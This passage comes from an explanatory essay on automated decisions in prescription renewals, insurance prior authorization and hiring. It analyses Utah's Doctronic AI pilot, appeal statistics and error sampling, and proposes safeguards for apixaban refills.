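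A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, which would leave about 22 of the 720 in which neither did. But this second review could only raise the agreement rate, because nobody reviewed the 655 approvals again. Two physicians might have disagreed about some of those as well.

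The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since begun an independent review. The physicians also worked from information the AI had gathered, so they could notice a missing lab result but not a symptom the patient had never mentioned.

Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. As with a card issuer's threshold, approving more of the 87 will also mean approving some of the 193, unless the AI gets better at telling the cases apart.

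About three months in, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Since physicians were checking everything, this says little about how safe the AI would be alone. The numbers are also small. If *n* patients have used a system and none has come to serious harm, the true rate of harm could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about

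3 / *n*.

For 250 patients the limit is 1.2%, or one in 83. If the next 1,000 also come to no harm, it falls to 0.24%, or one in 417, which would still be a very high rate for routine renewals. The calculation also assumes that someone reports every serious harm.

Monthly samples won't reliably find rare mistakes either. Suppose the AI issues 10,000 renewals in a month and ten of them are dangerous. A random 5% sample has a

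0.95^10 ≈ 60%

chance of missing all ten. With a 10% sample, the chance is still 35%.

### Mistakes that nobody reports

A cardholder can recognize a false charge on a statement, but a patient whose kidneys slowly get worse on an unsuitable dose may not suspect the dose. The hospital that treats the patient may not know that an AI renewed the prescription. Doctronic has to report any harm it becomes aware of, but it relies on someone telling it. When a patient gets worse after an insurer refuses a treatment, the illness itself is as plausible a cause as the refusal.

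Employers never see how rejected applicants would have done the job, which is a severe form of the missing-outcome problem with refused payments. An employer could interview a random few of the applicants its software rejects, which takes an hour each but doesn't risk a fraud loss, as approving random payments does. *Hiring as Exploration* (Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman, 2020) tested a related idea on a company's past applications. The algorithm gave extra weight to kinds of applicants it had little data on, and it chose better and more diverse candidates for interview than the company's recruiters had. However, the researchers mostly judged quality by whether an applicant would get an offer, rather than by how well they would do the job.

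Rejected applicants can apply elsewhere, but this helps less if employers use the same software. Suppose each screening tool wrongly rejects half of qualified applicants. A qualified person who applies to ten employers with independent tools has about a 0.1% chance of being rejected by all ten. If all ten use one tool that scores the applicant the same way each time, the chance is 50%.

A lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software, may show how far this happens in practice. In May 2025, a federal judge in California preliminarily allowed applicants aged 40 and over to bring an age discrimination claim together. According to the ruling, Workday said its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. Workday denies that its tools make hiring decisions.

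### Appeals as evidence of error

Medicare Advantage is the version of Medicare that private insurers run. In 2023, those insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment, according to the health research group KFF. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

It's tempting to conclude that four refusals in five were wrong, but people choose which refusals to appeal, and they probably appeal the strongest cases more often. As a share of all refusals, the successful appeals come to

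0.117 × 0.817 ≈ 9.6%.

Nobody checked the 88.3% of decisions that were not appealed, so the error rate could be anywhere from 9.6%, if all of those were correct, to almost 98%, if all were wrong. Even the lower figure may be too high, because it counts every successful appeal as the correction of a mistake. Sometimes the doctor had left out a document and sent it with the appeal.

A random sample gives a much better estimate of how many refusals are wrong. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department published a review of 250 refusals, drawn at random from those issued by 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers during one week in June 2019. It found that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 82%, but at that rate 3.2 million refusals would include more than 400,000 mistakes. Such a review is also easier than releasing suspicious card payments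 at random, because an expert can reread the medical file after a refusal without exposing anyone to a loss.

The plaintiffs in a 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth say that a tool for predicting how much care patients need after leaving the hospital has a 90% error rate, because patients win more than 90% of appeals. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those figures, appeals have shown about 0.18% of refusals to be wrong and provide almost no evidence about the rest. UnitedHealth says it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions.

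A low appeal rate doesn't prove that decisions are accurate. People may accept a refusal because it was right, or they may be too ill to fight it or not know that they can. Rejected job applicants usually can't appeal, so even this weak evidence is unavailable for most hiring decisions.

### Harm with no upper limit

A prescription has no equivalent of a credit limit to cap the harm. Utah's list of drugs the AI can renew includes cetirizine, an allergy tablet, and apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause fatal bleeding, and the fee is $4 for either drug.

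The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) objected to two clauses in Doctronic's terms of service. One caps damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater, and the other says the company can't be liable for malpractice. Someone who paid for one renewal a month would have paid $24 in six months, so they could have claimed at most $200, even for a stroke. The state wants the malpractice clause removed and the cap lifted for renewals in the pilot.

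The agreement leaves a patient's right to sue intact. But according to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford found it unclear about Doctronic's accountability for errors that injure patients. A lawsuit is a slow and expensive form of individual recourse. No rule comparable to the $50 limit on credit card losses entitles an injured patient to compensation without a dispute about fault.

A wrongful denial of benefits is partly reversible, because a state can later pay the money it owed. But the payment can't undo an eviction in the meantime, and some claimants die before it could help them. GAO counted almost 110,000 Americans who died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on a disability appeal. The count doesn't show that waiting caused any of these deaths.

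### What people do now

Those disability claimants were waiting mostly for people rather than software. In 2024, the first decision on a disability claim took more than seven months on average. A fair test of automation compares it with such delays and with the mistakes people make.

The Utah pilot is harder to criticize when compared with how prescriptions are already renewed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out that clinicians covering for a colleague often approve refills from a queue with little individual review. Telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for patients whose records they have never seen, and most states let pharmacists supply an emergency refill based only on the dispensing history. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a new patient can wait weeks or months for an appointment.

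Delay can also be dangerous. The state cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but that share includes people who can't afford the drug, and a faster renewal won't help them. The state does not yet have robust evidence that the pilot improves patients' health.

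The AI also lacks information that some of these people have. It has records of the drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but not blood pressure readings, lab results or a doctor's notes. The state concedes that the missing records matter most for long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. A pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, but the AI can't (Drug Topics, 2026).

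It nevertheless decided against requiring access to a patient's records, and recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share them or accept a free telehealth visit. One of its reasons was that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which records matter most. This is hard to reconcile with the list itself, which includes statins and the diabetes drug metformin. The state says in the same document that liver tests matter for statins and kidney tests for metformin.

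Human decisions in hiring also have a poor record. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American employers. The employers were about two percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names. Software trained on such decisions could repeat the pattern, but software can also do part of the work and leave the decision to people. In an experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025), either an AI or a human interviewed 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs, and human recruiters made the decisions in both groups. The AI's interviews led to 12% more job offers and 17% higher retention after 30 days.

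### Automatic approvals and human refusals

WISeR and Medicaid both let software approve but not refuse by itself. There are good reasons for this in insurance. A wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, although some patients will get an operation they did not need. The insurer can afford the loss and can measure it later by checking a sample of approvals. A wrong refusal can harm the patient, and a clinician has to review the case before any refusal.

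Letting software approve requests but leaving refusals to clinicians also saves work. Medicare Advantage insurers approved about 94% of nearly 50 million requests in 2023. If software could approve nine in ten immediately, clinicians would have about five million left to read. But they might read those less fairly, because a clinician who sees only the cases that software did not approve may start to treat the lack of approval as a recommendation to refuse.

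Approving a prescription is often more dangerous than refusing one, because approval puts the drug in the patient's hands. Once the second phase begins, Utah's AI will approve prescriptions by itself, and physicians will handle the uncertain cases. Automating only approvals therefore protects patients from careless refusals, but not from the harm that most worries the medical board.

A request that software fails to approve can also end up refused without anyone deciding to refuse it. In 2023, federal officials found that computer systems in about 30 states were checking whether whole households qualified for automatic Medicaid renewal, when they should have checked each person. Children often qualify at higher family incomes than their parents do, but if a parent's eligibility was in doubt and the family did not return the renewal form, the children could lose coverage too. Nearly 500,000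 people were due to regain coverage. Because one faulty rule had affected all of them, officials could correct the mistake in bulk, which is much harder when thousands of caseworkers each make different mistakes.

Employers can't separate approvals from refusals in this way. If software picks 20 applicants out of 500 for interview, it also turns down the other 480.

### Narrowing one task: renewing a blood thinner

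Apixaban helps prevent strokes by making blood clot less easily. Too high a dose can cause serious bleeding, and suddenly running out can lead to a stroke, so neither approving nor refusing a renewal is safe when the AI is in doubt. The original agreement allowed the AI, after an interview, to renew a prescription for 90 days.

In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed tighter rules for apixaban and two similar drugs. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list of drugs the AI could refill. Before each refill of apixaban, the AI would ask about unusual bruising or bleeding, signs of bleeding in the brain, new use of drugs such as aspirin, and recent or planned procedures. If the patient answered yes to any question, the case would go to a physician. The patient would also need current lab results on file, a kidney check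 with a physician after about 90 days, and a physician's review twice a year after that.

The first refill would last only 30 days. If a patient's kidneys start to fail at a random point between refills, the average wait until the next set of questions would fall from 45 days to 15.

When the AI refers an uncertain case to a physician but the patient reports no bleeding or other warning sign, the state could also let the patient have a few days' supply while the physician decides. Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of up to 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The state could have Doctronic contact every patient two weeks after a refill and, with their consent, check hospital records for bleeds and strokes. A fund that Doctronic pays into could compensate patients for serious bleeding without requiring proof of fault, as a federal program does for some vaccine injuries.

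| Condition | 90-day renewal after an interview | Narrowed version |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Only if someone reports harm | Follow-up after two weeks, lab results and hospital records |
| Reversibility | A bleed or stroke may be permanent | The same, but a physician can correct a wrong dose sooner |
| Stakes | Up to 90 days on an unsuitable dose | 30 days at first, with riskier patients sent to a physician |
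| Statistical recourse | None, only a lawsuit | Fixed compensation for serious bleeding |

With these limits, three of the four conditions improve considerably, but patients lose some convenience. A patient on apixaban would deal with a physician at least twice in the first year, and the AI would handle only the refills in between. For cetirizine, which Americans can buy without a prescription, hardly any of these limits would be worth the inconvenience.
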